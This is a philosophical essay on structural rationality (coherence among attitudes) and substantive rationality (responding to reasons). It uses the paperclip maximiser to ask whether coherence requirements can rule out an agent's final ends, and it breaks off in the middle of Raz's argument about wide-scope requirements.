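# Structural and substantive rationality, and which of them constrains an agent's ends

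## What are structural and substantive rationality?

In philosophy, structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes, and substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons. The paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible, illustrates the difference. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, implies that such an agent could be highly intelligent. A critic could call it irrational in either sense. To show that it is structurally irrational, the critic has to find a clash among the agent's own attitudes, such as its beliefs, intentions and preferences. The charge of substantive irrationality is that the maximiser gives no weight to the many reasons against turning the world into paperclips, so the critic has to show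 that those reasons exist and that they bear on an agent that does not care about them.

In this literature, an attitude is a mental state that can be assessed as rational or irrational. A headache can't be, so it is not an attitude. The standard examples are beliefs, intentions and preferences. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, add emotions, since it makes sense to criticise someone for fearing what she knows to be harmless. An end is something an agent aims at, and a final end is something it aims at for its own sake. The maximiser wants steel only as a means to making paperclips, which are its final end.

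A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude or an action. In *Reasons and rationality*, the philosopher John Broome distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons, which help to explain why a person does something. The prospect of more paperclips motivates the maximiser, but that doesn't settle whether it counts in favour of any attitude or action.

The rules of structural rationality are coherence requirements, such as the requirement to intend the means one believes necessary to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. A believer in astrology, by contrast, may have consistent beliefs. Her failing is substantive because her belief in astrology conflicts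 with the evidence, which supplies reasons for and against belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who resembles the maximiser. His strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, he knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it, and he intends to press it. His attitudes are coherent. Whether he *ought* to press the button depends on where reasons come from. He ought to if they come from an agent's own desires, but presumably not if they come from what is valuable independently of his desires. The same is true of the maximiser. There is no conflict among its attitudes in the bare description of it, and we can't judge whether it ignores reasons without a theory of what reasons there are.

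### The marks of structural rationality

Four features commonly distinguish judgements of structural rationality from judgements about reasons. First, judgements of structural rationality concern combinations of attitudes. Someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it is not may have poor evidence for one or both beliefs, but she is incoherent because she holds them together. Similarly, the shopper with the bike has an intention, a belief and no further intention, each of which might be unobjectionable alone. The absent intention counts here as part of the combination.

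This mark has exceptions for both kinds of irrationality. Broome suggests that believing a single explicit contradiction, of the form "*p* and not-*p*", is structurally irrational by itself. And some failures to respond to reasons lie in a combination of attitudes. For example, it may be reasonable to intend to go to a job interview tomorrow, and reasonable to intend to wear swimming shorts tomorrow, but hardly reasonable to intend both.

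We can also judge a combination of attitudes incoherent without taking a view on the reasons for any of them. In the encyclopedia's example, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think he has good reasons only for the belief about income taxes, an anarcho-capitalist will think he has good reasons only for the belief about all taxes, and someone with no politics may have no opinion. All three can agree that Ravi's beliefs are incoherent. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, give an example involving intentions. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden and knows that she must keep track of her count to do so, but she cannot be bothered to keep track. Fogal and Worsnip think her project is worthless, but someone who thought it worthwhile would still have to admit that she was pursuing it incoherently.

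The judge does not need to know anything about the agent's situation either. Whether it is reasonable to intend to go to medical school depends on one's chances, the fees, and whether one would enjoy being a doctor. But if a person intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it, the judge can find fault without knowing any of that. Likewise, assessing a fan's belief that the Orioles will win today's baseball game requires knowing what evidence she has about the teams. But if she also believes that they will not win, the judge can call her incoherent without knowing her evidence.

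Finally, requirements of structural rationality are content-neutral, meaning that they restrict how attitudes fit together but not what the attitudes are about. It is incoherent to believe *p* and believe not-*p*, whatever proposition *p* is. It is also incoherent to intend to Φ, believe that to Φ one must Ψ, and not intend to Ψ, whatever actions Φ and Ψ are. This is as true when Φ is making paperclips as when it is curing malaria.

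The main obstacle to excluding the maximiser's end on grounds of coherence is that any fault in the maximiser seems to lie in *what* it wants, which a content-neutral requirement ignores. But the encyclopedia refers only to abstracting "at least somewhat" from content, which leaves room for arguments that coherence does constrain ends.

### Why philosophers drew the distinction

Philosophers were working with the idea of structural rationality well before it had that name. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall set out to refute the thesis, popular at the time, that all of an agent's normative reasons depend on her desires or ends. One argument for the thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, goes like this:

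1. It is irrational not to intend the means one believes necessary to one's ends.
2. So a person who does not intend those means fails to respond to her reasons.
3. So her reasons depend strongly on her ends.

Suppose Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible. She believes the most violent way is with a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational in some way. If she is irrational because she is neglecting a reason, then she has a strong reason to kill Jay with a cleaver, and she gave it to herself simply by adopting a murderous end. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when an immoral or unreasonable attitude generates reasons for other attitudes or actions of the same kind.

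Darwall accepted the starting point but rejected the step from 1 to 2. (One could also resist the step from 2 to 3.) He argued that Jo's irrationality consists in breaking a requirement of coherence, and that nothing follows from this about what she has reason to do. Many philosophers hold that the requirement only forbids the combination, in which case she could satisfy it by giving up the plan to kill Jay. Darwall called such requirements principles of "relative rationality".

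The same problem arises for belief. Suppose that believing something gave a person a reason to believe whatever follows from it. Every proposition follows from itself, so, as Broome pointed out, simply holding any belief could make it reasonable. One can avoid this by saying that a person with inconsistent beliefs breaks a coherence requirement, while her evidence determines what she has reason to believe.

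Scanlon's *Structural Irrationality* (2007) seems to have been the first work to use the now standard term "structural" in its present sense. Darwall's distinction matters for the maximiser because it separates the charge of incoherence from the charge of ignoring reasons. If having an end could create reasons to pursue it, the maximiser would have strong reasons for every step towards more paperclips, and a critic who said that it was ignoring reasons would have to account for all the reasons it was heeding. Given the distinction, the critic can grant that the maximiser would be incoherent if it neglected the means to its end, and still deny that it has any reason to make a single paperclip.

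### How the two kinds relate

Fogal and Worsnip defend what they call dualism, the view that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and are distinct from each other. They argue for it by counting the mistakes in an example. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. The first belief goes against his evidence. After several failed attempts to fly, he also believes that he cannot fly. He now seems irrational in a further way, but his evidence supports this new belief, so the further mistake cannot be another failure to respond to evidence.

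Tom's brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, but he draws the obvious conclusion that he can fly. Tim is less rational than Tom in that two of his beliefs go against the evidence and only one of Tom's does, but he is more rational in that his beliefs are consistent. These verdicts contradict each other unless "rational" has two senses. Talia makes both kinds of mistake with her intentions. She takes up a pointless project and then does not intend to do what it requires.

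If the maximiser is irrational at all, it seems to be irrational in the way Tim is. It pursues its end consistently, and if the end is a bad one, this consistency only gives it more intentions that its reasons do not support.

Fogal, in *When Things Fail to Fit Together*, thinks that the debate uses too thin a notion of coherence. He gives the brothers a sister, Tam, who does not care about Superman but believes that he can fly and that he loves pasta. In Fogal's terms, her attitudes are weakly coherent because they do not clash, but they do not support one another, so they lack the strong coherence of attitudes that positively fit together, as Tim's do. The distinction offers little help against the maximiser, since an agent whose every plan serves one end would seem to have both kinds of coherence.

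One rival to dualism is Broome's view that coherence is the whole of rationality. On this view, failing to do what one's reasons require does not in itself make a person irrational, though Broome does not deny that there are normative reasons or that people ought to do what their reasons require.

Ralph Wedgwood holds that the two supposed kinds of rationality are the same. On his view, an agent's evidence consists in, or at least depends on, her own mental states. Someone who believes against her evidence therefore has mental states that stand in a bad relation to one another, which can be counted as a broad kind of incoherence. Fogal and Worsnip reply with an example of two people who, in August 2020, are 95 per cent confident that Joe Biden will be president the following year, on evidence that does not warrant so much confidence. One has misjudged how strong the evidence is. The other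 correctly judges that it does not warrant 95 per cent confidence, but is 95 per cent confident anyway. Only the second person has attitudes that clash with each other. The reply is persuasive, and the narrower notion of incoherence is the useful one here. On the broad notion, the maximiser would count as incoherent whenever it disregarded any reason its evidence gave it, so the charge that its attitudes clash would no longer be separate from the charge that it ignores reasons.

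Other philosophers keep the two notions apart but explain one in terms of the other. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord explain incoherence through reasons, arguing that an incoherent set of attitudes always includes one that the agent's reasons do not support. Michael Smith and Julia Markovits instead explain reasons through coherence. On their kind of view, roughly, an agent has a reason to do something if she would be motivated to do it were her attitudes coherent.

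On this last proposal, if the maximiser has no incoherence to correct, it has reason to make paperclips and no reason to stop. We can therefore charge it with ignoring reasons only if we can show that it is incoherent. But the proposal faces serious objections. There is usually more than one way to repair an incoherence, so the proposal may leave an agent's reasons radically indeterminate. It is also unclear how to extend it to reasons for belief, since the astrologer's trouble is with the evidence and not with what she would be motivated to do.

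### Does rationality depend only on the mind?

Broome's main argument for confining rationality to coherence is that you can fail to respond to a reason and still be rational. *Is rationality normative?* (Broome, 2007) gives the example of a fish in front of you that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a reason not to eat the fish. But there may be no obvious sign of it, so you might not believe it is there, and you might eat the fish and still be rational. Rationality therefore cannot consist in responding correctly to reasons.

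*Rationality versus normativity* (Broome 2021) gives a more general form of the argument. Its central premise is that rationality *supervenes* on the mind, meaning that if a person's other mental properties would be the same in two situations, she is equally rational in both. Suppose two diners are alike in every thought and experience, but one has a contaminated fish and the other a safe one. The premise implies that they are equally rational. Yet only the first has a decisive reason not to eat, so if both eat, only she does what her reasons forbid. Rationality and compliance with reasons must therefore be different properties.

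Broome adds that actions also pose a problem. Suppose you ought to insure your house, and you fill in the form and pay the premium, but a clause you didn't read excludes cedar shingle roofs like yours. You have failed to do what you ought to do, though your mind is the same as it would have been if you had succeeded.

In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip concludes from the salmonella case that substantive rationality requires a response only to evidence-relative reasons, the reasons an agent's evidence makes available to her. The diner's evidence gave her no reason to avoid the fish, so defenders of substantive rationality need not call her irrational.

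Fogal and Worsnip use another pair of cases to show that the standard is also stricter than coherence. In both, a person drinks petrol, believing it is gin and tonic. In the first, he ordered a gin and tonic at a bar, and what the barman served him looks and smells right. In the second, the liquid looks and smells like petrol and is in a mechanic's garage. The liquid and the belief are the same in both cases. Only the evidence differs, and in an ordinary sense of the word it is irrational to drink in the garage but not in the bar. Coherence cannot account for this difference, because the drinker in the garage may be acting entirely in line with his own beliefs.

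Broome answers that "rational" has always gone with "reason" as the name of a mental faculty, and that philosophers only recently invented the sense that ties it to normative reasons. He imagines someone who ought to do something but believes, on good though misleading evidence, that she ought not to, and he doubts that any ordinary speaker would call it rational for her to do it. Fogal and Worsnip observe that the example counts only against a standard that includes all the reasons there are. They also point out that Broome uses the sense he rejects. He says there is nothing irrational about the person's false belief, on the ground that good evidence supports it, and so he assesses the belief by the reasons for it.

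A harder question for the defenders is whether responding to evidence-relative reasons depends only on the mind. Kiesewetter, in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*, agrees with Broome that rationality depends only on the mind, so he must hold that responding to these reasons does too. He imagines two detectives, Goodsmith and Badsmith, who share all their mental properties and are hunting a murderer in the woods. Each has the experience of seeing someone disappear behind a tree, but someone is there only in Goodsmith's case. Goodsmith has a reason to believe that the murderer is hiding there, namely that someone disappeared behind the tree. Badsmith cannot have that reason, because nobody disappeared. Kiesewetter answers with what he calls the backup view, on which Badsmith has a different reason of equal strength, namely that someone *appeared* to vanish behind the tree. Both detectives'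 reasons therefore require the same belief.

Broome doubts that the fact and the appearance are equally strong reasons. Suppose the detectives know that only the murderer could be nearby, but have a fairly reliable report that the murderer is in a distant city. If someone really did disappear behind the tree, that fact is conclusive, whereas the mere appearance of it is not, given the report. Kiesewetter rejects the objection, but it challenges anyone who holds both that facts about the world are reasons and that rationality depends on the mind alone. The case of the uninsured house is less troublesome for him, because he can define rationality as responsiveness only to reasons for mental states, not for actions. Intentions and preferences are mental states, so even this restricted definition would apply to the maximiser.

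Part of the disagreement is about how to use the word "irrational". Suppose the maximiser's evidence gives it decisive reasons against its plans, but it carries on with no conflict among its attitudes. Fogal and Worsnip would call it substantively irrational. Broome would say that it does not intend what it ought to intend, but would not call it irrational. Both descriptions allow the same criticism of the maximiser, and both presuppose that an agent can have reasons against an end it is wholly content to pursue.

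## Does coherence require a particular attitude or only forbid combinations?

An agent whose attitudes clash can usually remove the clash in more than one way, and philosophers disagree about whether coherence requirements favour one way over the others. On the narrow-scope reading, an agent that has certain attitudes must also have a particular further attitude. On the wide-scope reading, it must only avoid the clashing combination, which it can do by revising any of the attitudes involved. So if an agent has a bad end, under a narrow-scope requirement it may have to take steps towards that end, whereas under a wide-scope one it can give the end up instead.

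The debate mostly concerns two requirements. The means-end requirement is to intend the means one believes necessary to one's ends, and the shopper with the bike breaks it. The enkratic requirement is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do. *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality* (Demircioglu 2024) gives the example of a smoker who believes he ought to quit but does not intend to. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

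Way's *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* states both requirements in both forms. In the table below, B stands for "you believe that", I for "you intend to", O for "you ought to" and R for "rationality requires that". N is the proposition that Ψ-ing is necessary for Φ-ing.

| Requirement | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Enkratic | BOΦ → R(IΦ). If you believe that you ought to Φ, rationality requires that you intend to Φ. | R(BOΦ → IΦ). Rationality requires that, if you believe that you ought to Φ, you intend to Φ. |
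| Means-end | (IΦ & BN) → R(IΨ). If you intend to Φ and believe that Ψ-ing is necessary for Φ-ing, rationality requires that you intend to Ψ. | R((IΦ & BN) → IΨ). Rationality requires that, if you intend to Φ and believe that Ψ-ing is necessary for Φ-ing, you intend to Ψ. |

The forms differ only in what R applies to, which is the last intention in the narrow forms and the whole conditional in the wide forms. The arrow is the logician's "if", so "*p* → *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. The wide enkratic requirement therefore forbids believing that you ought to Φ while not intending to Φ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, defenders of wide scope can state their view as a ban like this and avoid a dispute about what ordinary sentences containing "if" and "ought" mean.

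### Ava's belief

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose that she does not yet intend to do it. On the narrow reading, we can argue as follows:

1. If Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life, rationality requires her to intend to extinguish it: BOΦ → R(IΦ).
2. Ava believes that she ought to extinguish human life: BOΦ.
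3. So rationality requires her to intend to extinguish human life: R(IΦ).

This is an instance of modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Philosophers say that the requirement in line 3 *detaches*.

On the wide reading, line 1 becomes R(BOΦ → IΦ), and line 3 no longer follows. Modus ponens needs a conditional as a premise, but line 1 is now a statement about what rationality requires, and the conditional is only part of it. Suppose a law forbids driving without a licence. A woman who drives can obey it by getting a licence or by giving up driving, so the fact that she drives does not imply that the law requires her to get a licence. To derive line 3, we would need an extra principle, factual detachment, which says that if *p* is true, and rationality requires that if *p* then *q*, then rationality requires *q*. Broome and many others reject this principle.

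The readings also differ in symmetry. Ava can comply with the wide requirement either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief, but she can comply with the narrow one only by forming the intention. If she drops the belief, the narrow requirement stops applying to her, but she has not done what it required while she held the belief. Way finds this implausible when the belief was irrational. Someone who gives up a belief that came from wishful thinking, and never forms the matching intention, does not seem to have failed to do anything rationality required.

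A defender of narrow scope could answer that the requirement is only structural, and that what coherence requires of Ava may be substantively irrational. This answer is hard to accept if we also assume that people ought to do what rationality requires of them. Ava then ought to intend to extinguish human life simply because she believes that she ought to extinguish it, which is bootstrapping, as in the case of Jo and the cleaver. If we assume only that there is always *some* reason to do what rationality requires, then Ava has only some reason to intend this, but Brunero, in *Rationality and Normativity*, finds that counterintuitive too. If I falsely believe that I ought to speed through a school zone, my mistake doesn't seem to give me any reason to intend to do it.

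Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* uses an example to illustrate that weakening the narrow requirement also creates a problem. You are at a fair and intend to ride the rollercoaster. You believe that you must stand in line to ride it, but you do not intend to stand in line. If you ought not to be at the fair at all, it is false that you ought to intend to stand in line. It is more plausible that your intention to ride gives you a reason to stand in line. But people often have some reason to do a thing and rightly don't do it, so having a reason wouldn't explain why you are definitely going wrong. A ban on the combination explains this without implying that you ought to stand in line.

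The bootstrapping objection supports the wide-scope reading only if there is reason to be coherent, which is disputed. In *Why be rational*, Kolodny (2005) holds that some rational requirements have narrow scope. Reasons to comply with them would lead to bootstrapping, and he takes this as grounds for denying that there are reasons to comply with rational requirements in general.

The wide reading may not avoid bootstrapping entirely, either. Kieran Setiya raised the case of an agent who cannot revise one of her attitudes. Suppose that Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief. She can then comply with the wide requirement only by forming the intention. If she ought to comply, and ought to take any means necessary to doing what she ought, then she ought to intend to extinguish human life after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome rejects the principle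 about necessary means, while Michael Bratman holds that the reason to be coherent lapses when an agent can't change the relevant attitude. A maximiser that could not give up its end would raise the same difficulty. If it were also sure of its beliefs about the means, it could be coherent only by taking those means.

### Is dropping the belief as good as forming the intention?

Defenders of narrow scope think the symmetry of the wide reading is a fault. Ava's belief is so bad that we are glad when she drops it, but the smoker's belief that he ought to quit is sensible. He might form the intention to quit because of that belief, or he might drop the belief because he is not going to quit anyway. Mark Schroeder calls dropping the belief the vice of rationalisation, and he objects that on the wide reading this is no worse than following one's conscience. He makes a similar point about means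 and ends in a passage that Demircioglu quotes. Freddie loves to dance and thinks a party is his only chance to do it, but he stays at home. If he then decides that nobody will be dancing there after all, his attitudes no longer clash, but Schroeder thinks rationality does not permit him to remove the clash this way.

Way replies that being rational requires more than avoiding forbidden combinations, because it also matters on what basis one forms and drops attitudes. Someone who holds a belief out of wishful thinking is not rational in holding it, even if it is a rational belief to hold. Every theory of rationality therefore needs separate rules about basing, and Way thinks these rules explain what is wrong with rationalisation. Believing that one ought to quit is a suitable basis for intending to quit, but believing that one won't quit is not a suitable basis for ceasing to believe that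 one ought to.

Way sketches a possible explanation, on which one attitude is a suitable basis for another only if the second must be correct whenever the first is. If the smoker is right that he ought to quit, then it is correct for him to intend to quit. But he may be right that he will not quit and still be wrong to conclude that he need not, since people do not always do what they ought.

Schroeder anticipates this kind of reply and warns that it brings back the narrow requirement. If some further rule forbids the smoker to drop his belief, he can only form the intention. Way's rule is weaker, because it forbids only dropping the belief *on a bad basis*. The difference matters in an example of Brunero's, in which a man believes that he ought to exercise now and does not intend to, but a wise doctor has forbidden him to exercise. He would do better to trust the doctor and give up the belief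 than to form the intention. The basing rules allow him to do so, and they would equally allow Ava to drop her belief on seeing how little supports it.

Kolodny objects to symmetry by proposing that a wide requirement is genuine only if a person who breaks it could reason her way out in each of the permitted directions. Someone with contradictory beliefs can reason from either belief to dropping the other. But reasoning has to start from an attitude, and the smoker lacks the intention to quit, so he has nothing from which to reason to dropping his belief that he ought to quit. The wide enkratic requirement therefore fails the test.

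Way answers that the test is too demanding. The smoker may well *know* that he ought to quit. If so, he may have no rational way to stop believing it, but a belief can be rational even if one couldn't rationally drop it. This seems right, but it brings the two views closer together, because Way allows that the narrow requirement may in effect apply when the belief is rational and the agent has no rational way to drop it. The views then differ mainly about agents like Ava, whose starting attitude is itself irrational.

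Demircioglu's hybrid account tries to combine the two readings. Any route from incoherence to coherence is progress, so Freddie becomes more rational when he changes his mind. But some routes are better than others because they fit the character of the attitudes involved. If the smoker believes he ought to quit, we expect him to form the intention to quit. If he lacks the intention, we do not expect him to lack the belief, because people often come to believe they ought to do things they had no plan to do. Dropping the belief makes him partially rational in the structural sense, and forming the intention makes him fully so. Demircioglu compares this with a football team, which always does well to win but does better to win spectacularly.

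The hybrid account captures what is odd about Freddie, but it has an awkward consequence for Ava. Because it ranks the routes by how well they fit her attitudes, not by her grounds for taking them, it implies that she would be more structurally rational if she formed the intention to extinguish human life than if she dropped the belief. Way's separate rules about basing avoid this result and still prohibit rationalisation, which is a reason to prefer them.

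### States, processes and pressure

The examples so far treat the requirements as rules about *states*, the attitudes an agent has or lacks at a given moment. Read this way, the narrow and wide forms are each violated when, and only when, someone believes that she ought to Φ and does not intend to. They differ only over whether an agent who has dropped the belief has satisfied a requirement or is no longer subject to one.

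Some philosophers, including Kolodny, think that the important requirements govern processes, such as forming or dropping an attitude. As Way reports, Kolodny imagines a bolt of lightning that knocks out one of a person's two inconsistent beliefs. She is now coherent, but she did not get there by a rational process. Kolodny also argues that a rule can guide an agent only if it specifies how to respond, which a rule about states does not do. Way thinks that the wide view can also be stated as a rule about processes. An akratic agent would have to either form the intention or drop the belief, and the basing rules would determine which ways of doing so are acceptable.

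A related dispute is whether a requirement concerns a person's attitudes at one moment or over time. On the second view, if she believes now that she ought to Φ, she must intend to Φ later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view allows people a little time to adjust, which does not seem irrational. But it is hard to say how much time they should have. The second view also fits badly with wide scope. She can't later change the fact that she held the belief, so she can comply only by forming the intention.

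Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, doubts that structural rationality consists of strict requirements of either scope. He suggests that attitudes exert rational pressure on one another, which varies in strength and can point in opposite directions. Suppose a juror has heard the prosecution but not the defence, and believes there is considerable evidence of guilt. This belief puts some pressure on her to believe that the defendant is guilty, but not enough to require it. If she also believes that the local police are corrupt, that puts pressure on her in the other direction, and she should suspend judgement.

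Fogal argues against strict requirements on the ground that each has counterexamples. He takes one from Brunero, in which a father, Jack, believes he ought to punish his daughter. Jack also believes he lacks sufficient evidence for this, but he knows he can't shake the belief, and he decides not to punish her. He breaks the enkratic requirement, but his decision seems a rational way to handle a belief he himself distrusts. Fogal accepts that Jack is not fully coherent, but denies that Jack is irrational *because* he does not intend to punish his daughter. On Fogal's view, the conflict is between Jack's belief and his own view of the evidence for it.

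A defender of strict requirements could add an exception for cases like Jack's. Fogal expects that the exceptions would never end, and that whatever explained them would also explain why the remaining cases are irrational, so the requirement would explain nothing. He calls his argument suggestive rather than conclusive, but it does show that judging an agent's coherence may require looking at more of its attitudes than the two or three that a requirement mentions.

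### The paperclip factory

Suppose an agent intends to maximise the number of paperclips, believes that it needs a factory to do so and that it must form the intention to build one now, but does not intend to build one. The belief about timing matters because an agent that planned to decide about the factory next year might not be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality gives the example of a new student who intends to earn a doctorate but does not yet intend to submit the final paperwork. She is not incoherent if she trusts that she will intend to when the time comes.

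Without that excuse, the agent is incoherent on both readings. On the wide reading, it can restore coherence in three ways:

1. It can form the intention to build a factory.
2. It can give up the belief that it needs one.
3. It can give up the intention to maximise paperclips.

On the narrow reading, the agent can comply only by forming the intention to build a factory. If it gives up either of the other attitudes, the requirement no longer applies.

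Neither reading requires the agent to give up its end. The narrow reading requires it to intend the means, and the wide reading also permits it to abandon the end. Rules about what an attitude may be based on don't help a critic of the end. They forbid the agent to stop believing that it needs a factory just because it is not going to build one, though it could drop the belief on learning that an existing plant had spare capacity. Way thinks that it is typically unreasonable to give up an end merely because one is not going to take the means, so reluctance to build the factory would also be a poor reason to give up making paperclips. Once the agent intends to build the factory, its attitudes no longer conflict, and it keeps its end. Brunero makes the general point with two cases from Kant. A physician intends to heal a patient and a poisoner intends to kill a victim, but both are distracted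 and do not intend to prepare what they know they must prepare. They have the same structural fault, and each can correct it by forming the missing intention.

Now suppose that the agent comes to believe that it ought not to pursue paperclips. On the narrow reading of the enkratic requirement, it follows that rationality requires the agent to intend not to pursue them. The agent could form this intention and still intend to maximise paperclips, but holding both intentions would be incoherent. It can therefore form the required intention and remain coherent only by giving up the intention to maximise paperclips. So on the narrow reading, coherence excludes the end for as long as the agent holds the belief.

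On the narrow reading, the means-end requirement obliges the agent to intend to build the factory as long as it has its end, even though the enkratic requirement obliges it to intend to refrain from the project the factory is for. The agent can escape this conflict by giving up the end, since it then no longer needs the means. Still, it is odd for rationality to require an agent to intend to build something for a project it believes it ought not to pursue.

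On the wide reading, no such demands detach. The enkratic requirement and the ban on contradictory intentions together forbid the agent to combine its end with its new belief, but wide requirements alone do not rule out the end. The agent can comply by giving up the end and intending to refrain, or by dropping the belief and carrying on, provided that it also settles what to do about the factory.

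If we add Way's rules about basing, the agent can't drop the belief simply because it is going to make paperclips anyway, since that would be rationalisation. If the belief is well founded and the agent has no good grounds for doubting it, the only rational option is to give up the end. But if the agent formed the belief through a mistake in reasoning, it can correct the mistake, drop the belief and keep the end. How firmly the wide reading excludes the end therefore depends on the evidence for the belief, which is a matter of substantive rationality.

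On Fogal's view, the new belief puts pressure on the agent to abandon its end, and the pressure is presumably greater the more confident the agent is. A faint suspicion that paperclips are not worth pursuing might not be enough. His view also changes the verdict on the unbuilt factory. One of his counterexamples to the means-end requirement is a person who fails to intend a necessary means but also believes he shouldn't intend the end. Fogal thinks this person is incoherent, but not because he fails to intend the means. Likewise, once the agent believes it ought not to pursue paperclips, the fault no longer plausibly lies in its reluctance to build the factory, but in the clash between its end and that belief.

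All of this depends on the agent believing that it *ought not* to pursue paperclips. If it believes only that it has no obligation to make them, it can keep making them without breaking the enkratic requirement. The same is true if it has no beliefs about what it ought to do, and the description of the maximiser doesn't include any. The enkratic requirement is also content-neutral, so it can favour the end as well as exclude it. If an agent with no interest in paperclips came to believe that it ought to maximise them, the narrow reading would require it to intend to do so, just as it requires Ava to intend to extinguish human life.

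## Why should an agent be coherent?

Suppose the agent with the unbuilt paperclip factory agrees that its attitudes are incoherent, but asks why it should care. Kolodny's *Why be rational* raised this challenge for coherence requirements in general. To answer it, we would need a reason to satisfy these requirements as such, one that applies to anyone with incoherent attitudes, whatever those attitudes are about.

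Even if rationality requires coherence, people may have no reason to be coherent. Brunero points out that fashion requires people not to wear socks with sandals, and Catholicism requires them to attend Mass on Sundays, but a person may have no reason to comply with either requirement. He calls a set of requirements weakly normative if there is always some reason to comply, which other reasons may outweigh, and strongly normative if people always ought to comply. Everyday criticism seems to assume that rationality is strongly normative. When we tell a man that his religious beliefs are inconsistent, we seem to mean that he is not as he ought to be. But it is hard to show that rationality is even weakly normative.

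The challenge does not arise for substantive rationality, because nobody needs a further reason to do what they already have reason to do. If someone irrationally refuses a vaccine, the medical risks of going without it are the reason to have it. Likewise, if the maximiser has reasons not to turn the world into paperclips, those reasons explain why it should stop. The maximiser may deny that it has such reasons, but whether they exist is a separate question.

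It is harder to say what is good about coherence. Kant's poisoner could become coherent by preparing the poison, which would do no good. Perhaps coherence is good in itself, but lists of such goods usually contain friendship, pleasure, justice and the like, and Brunero says that adding coherence may look like a fetish for "psychic tidiness". Kolodny also doubts that a reason to be coherent could play any part in our thinking. We normally believe that it is raining because of the evidence, not because the belief would fit well with our other beliefs. That fit, like a bribe to believe that it is raining, has no bearing on whether it is. Philosophers call such considerations reasons of the wrong kind, and many deny that they are reasons for belief at all.

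### Coherence as a means to something else

Some philosophers answer that coherence serves something else that we have reason to want. Christine Korsgaard argues that we need it to be agents. If a person's intentions never led her to take any means to her ends, it would be hard to say that she was acting at all. Michael Bratman argues that we need coherence to govern our own lives, which requires having a position on what to do. If a person intends to go shopping and believes she must cycle there, but does not intend to get on her bike, it is unclear what her position is. Carl Mildenberger argues that coherence makes us interpretable to other people, who work out what we think and want partly by assuming that our attitudes fit together.

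The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to object to such proposals. One can deny that coherence always serves the further good, or deny that there is always a reason to pursue that good. Korsgaard's proposal seems open to the first objection, since the shopper is still an agent despite her lapse. Mildenberger's seems open to the second, since a spy may have every reason not to be interpretable. Bratman makes an exception for people who cannot change their attitudes, but they still seem incoherent, so self-governance does not explain what is wrong with incoherence in every case. The encyclopedia concludes that nobody has shown any existing proposal to be immune to both objections.

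Bastian (2025), in *The Normativity of Rationality: An Imperfect Duty to Be Coherent*, treats coherence as an imperfect duty. Such duties, like the duty to help others, leave some latitude about when to act on them. If coherence is like this, its defenders could make a weaker claim and may not have to find a reason against every incoherence.

None of these proposals would give a coherent paperclip maximiser a reason to change its end. It has all the agency that coherence can provide and a settled position on what to do. It is also unusually easy to interpret, since we can expect it to do whatever it thinks will produce the most paperclips. Korsgaard's separate argument that every agent must value humanity is more ambitious, because it would apply to the end itself.

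Ralph Wedgwood suggests that coherence helps us to do what is objectively choiceworthy. If maximising paperclips is not choiceworthy, the maximiser has a reason to change its end, but this reason does not come from coherence. In the maximiser's case, coherence only makes things worse, because an incoherent maximiser would probably do less damage.

### Coherence as a basic reason

In *Vindicating the Normativity of Rationality*, Southwood (2008) holds that we need not be troubled if we cannot find an independent justification for coherence. The encyclopedia compares this approach with H. A. Prichard's 1912 response to people who ask why they should be moral. Prichard argued that morality needs no justification from outside itself.

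Southwood still thinks we should explain what makes rational requirements normative. He says they are normative because they are demands of the agent's own standpoint, and she honours her own "first-personal authority" by complying with them. On this view, coherence need not bring the shopper any further benefit. She has decided to go shopping, and if she ignores what that involves, she fails to treat her own standpoint as having authority over her.

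Kolodny finds it fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake. Brunero objects to the analogy with morality because Prichard could claim that moral obligations are self-evident, but it is not self-evident that there is always a reason to be coherent. Coons and Faraci (2010) argue in *First-personal authority and the normativity of rationality* that the demands of a standpoint cannot both give reasons and resemble the requirements of rationality. They also argue that Southwood's proposal leads back to bootstrapping, since if Jo's standpoint gives her reasons, it is hard to see why it would not give her a reason to use the cleaver. Even sympathetic philosophers have found it difficult to defend a basic reason to be coherent. Daoust (2020) notes that Broome is convinced that consistency requirements are normative but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this.

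Southwood's proposal is particularly unhelpful to a critic of the paperclip maximiser. Only more paperclips matter from the maximiser's standpoint, so if that standpoint has authority, it supports the maximiser's end.

### Raz's argument

The wide-scope reading was supposed to let us say that there is a reason to be coherent without implying that bad ends generate reasons. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that it fails to do this. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she must make an offer to buy it, but has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Suppose we say, with the wide reading, that she has a reason to avoid this combination. Raz's argument then runs as follows:

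1. She has a reason to do one of two things: give up her intention to buy the car, or make an offer.
2. If she makes an offer, she conforms to that reason.
3. So she has a reason to make an offer.

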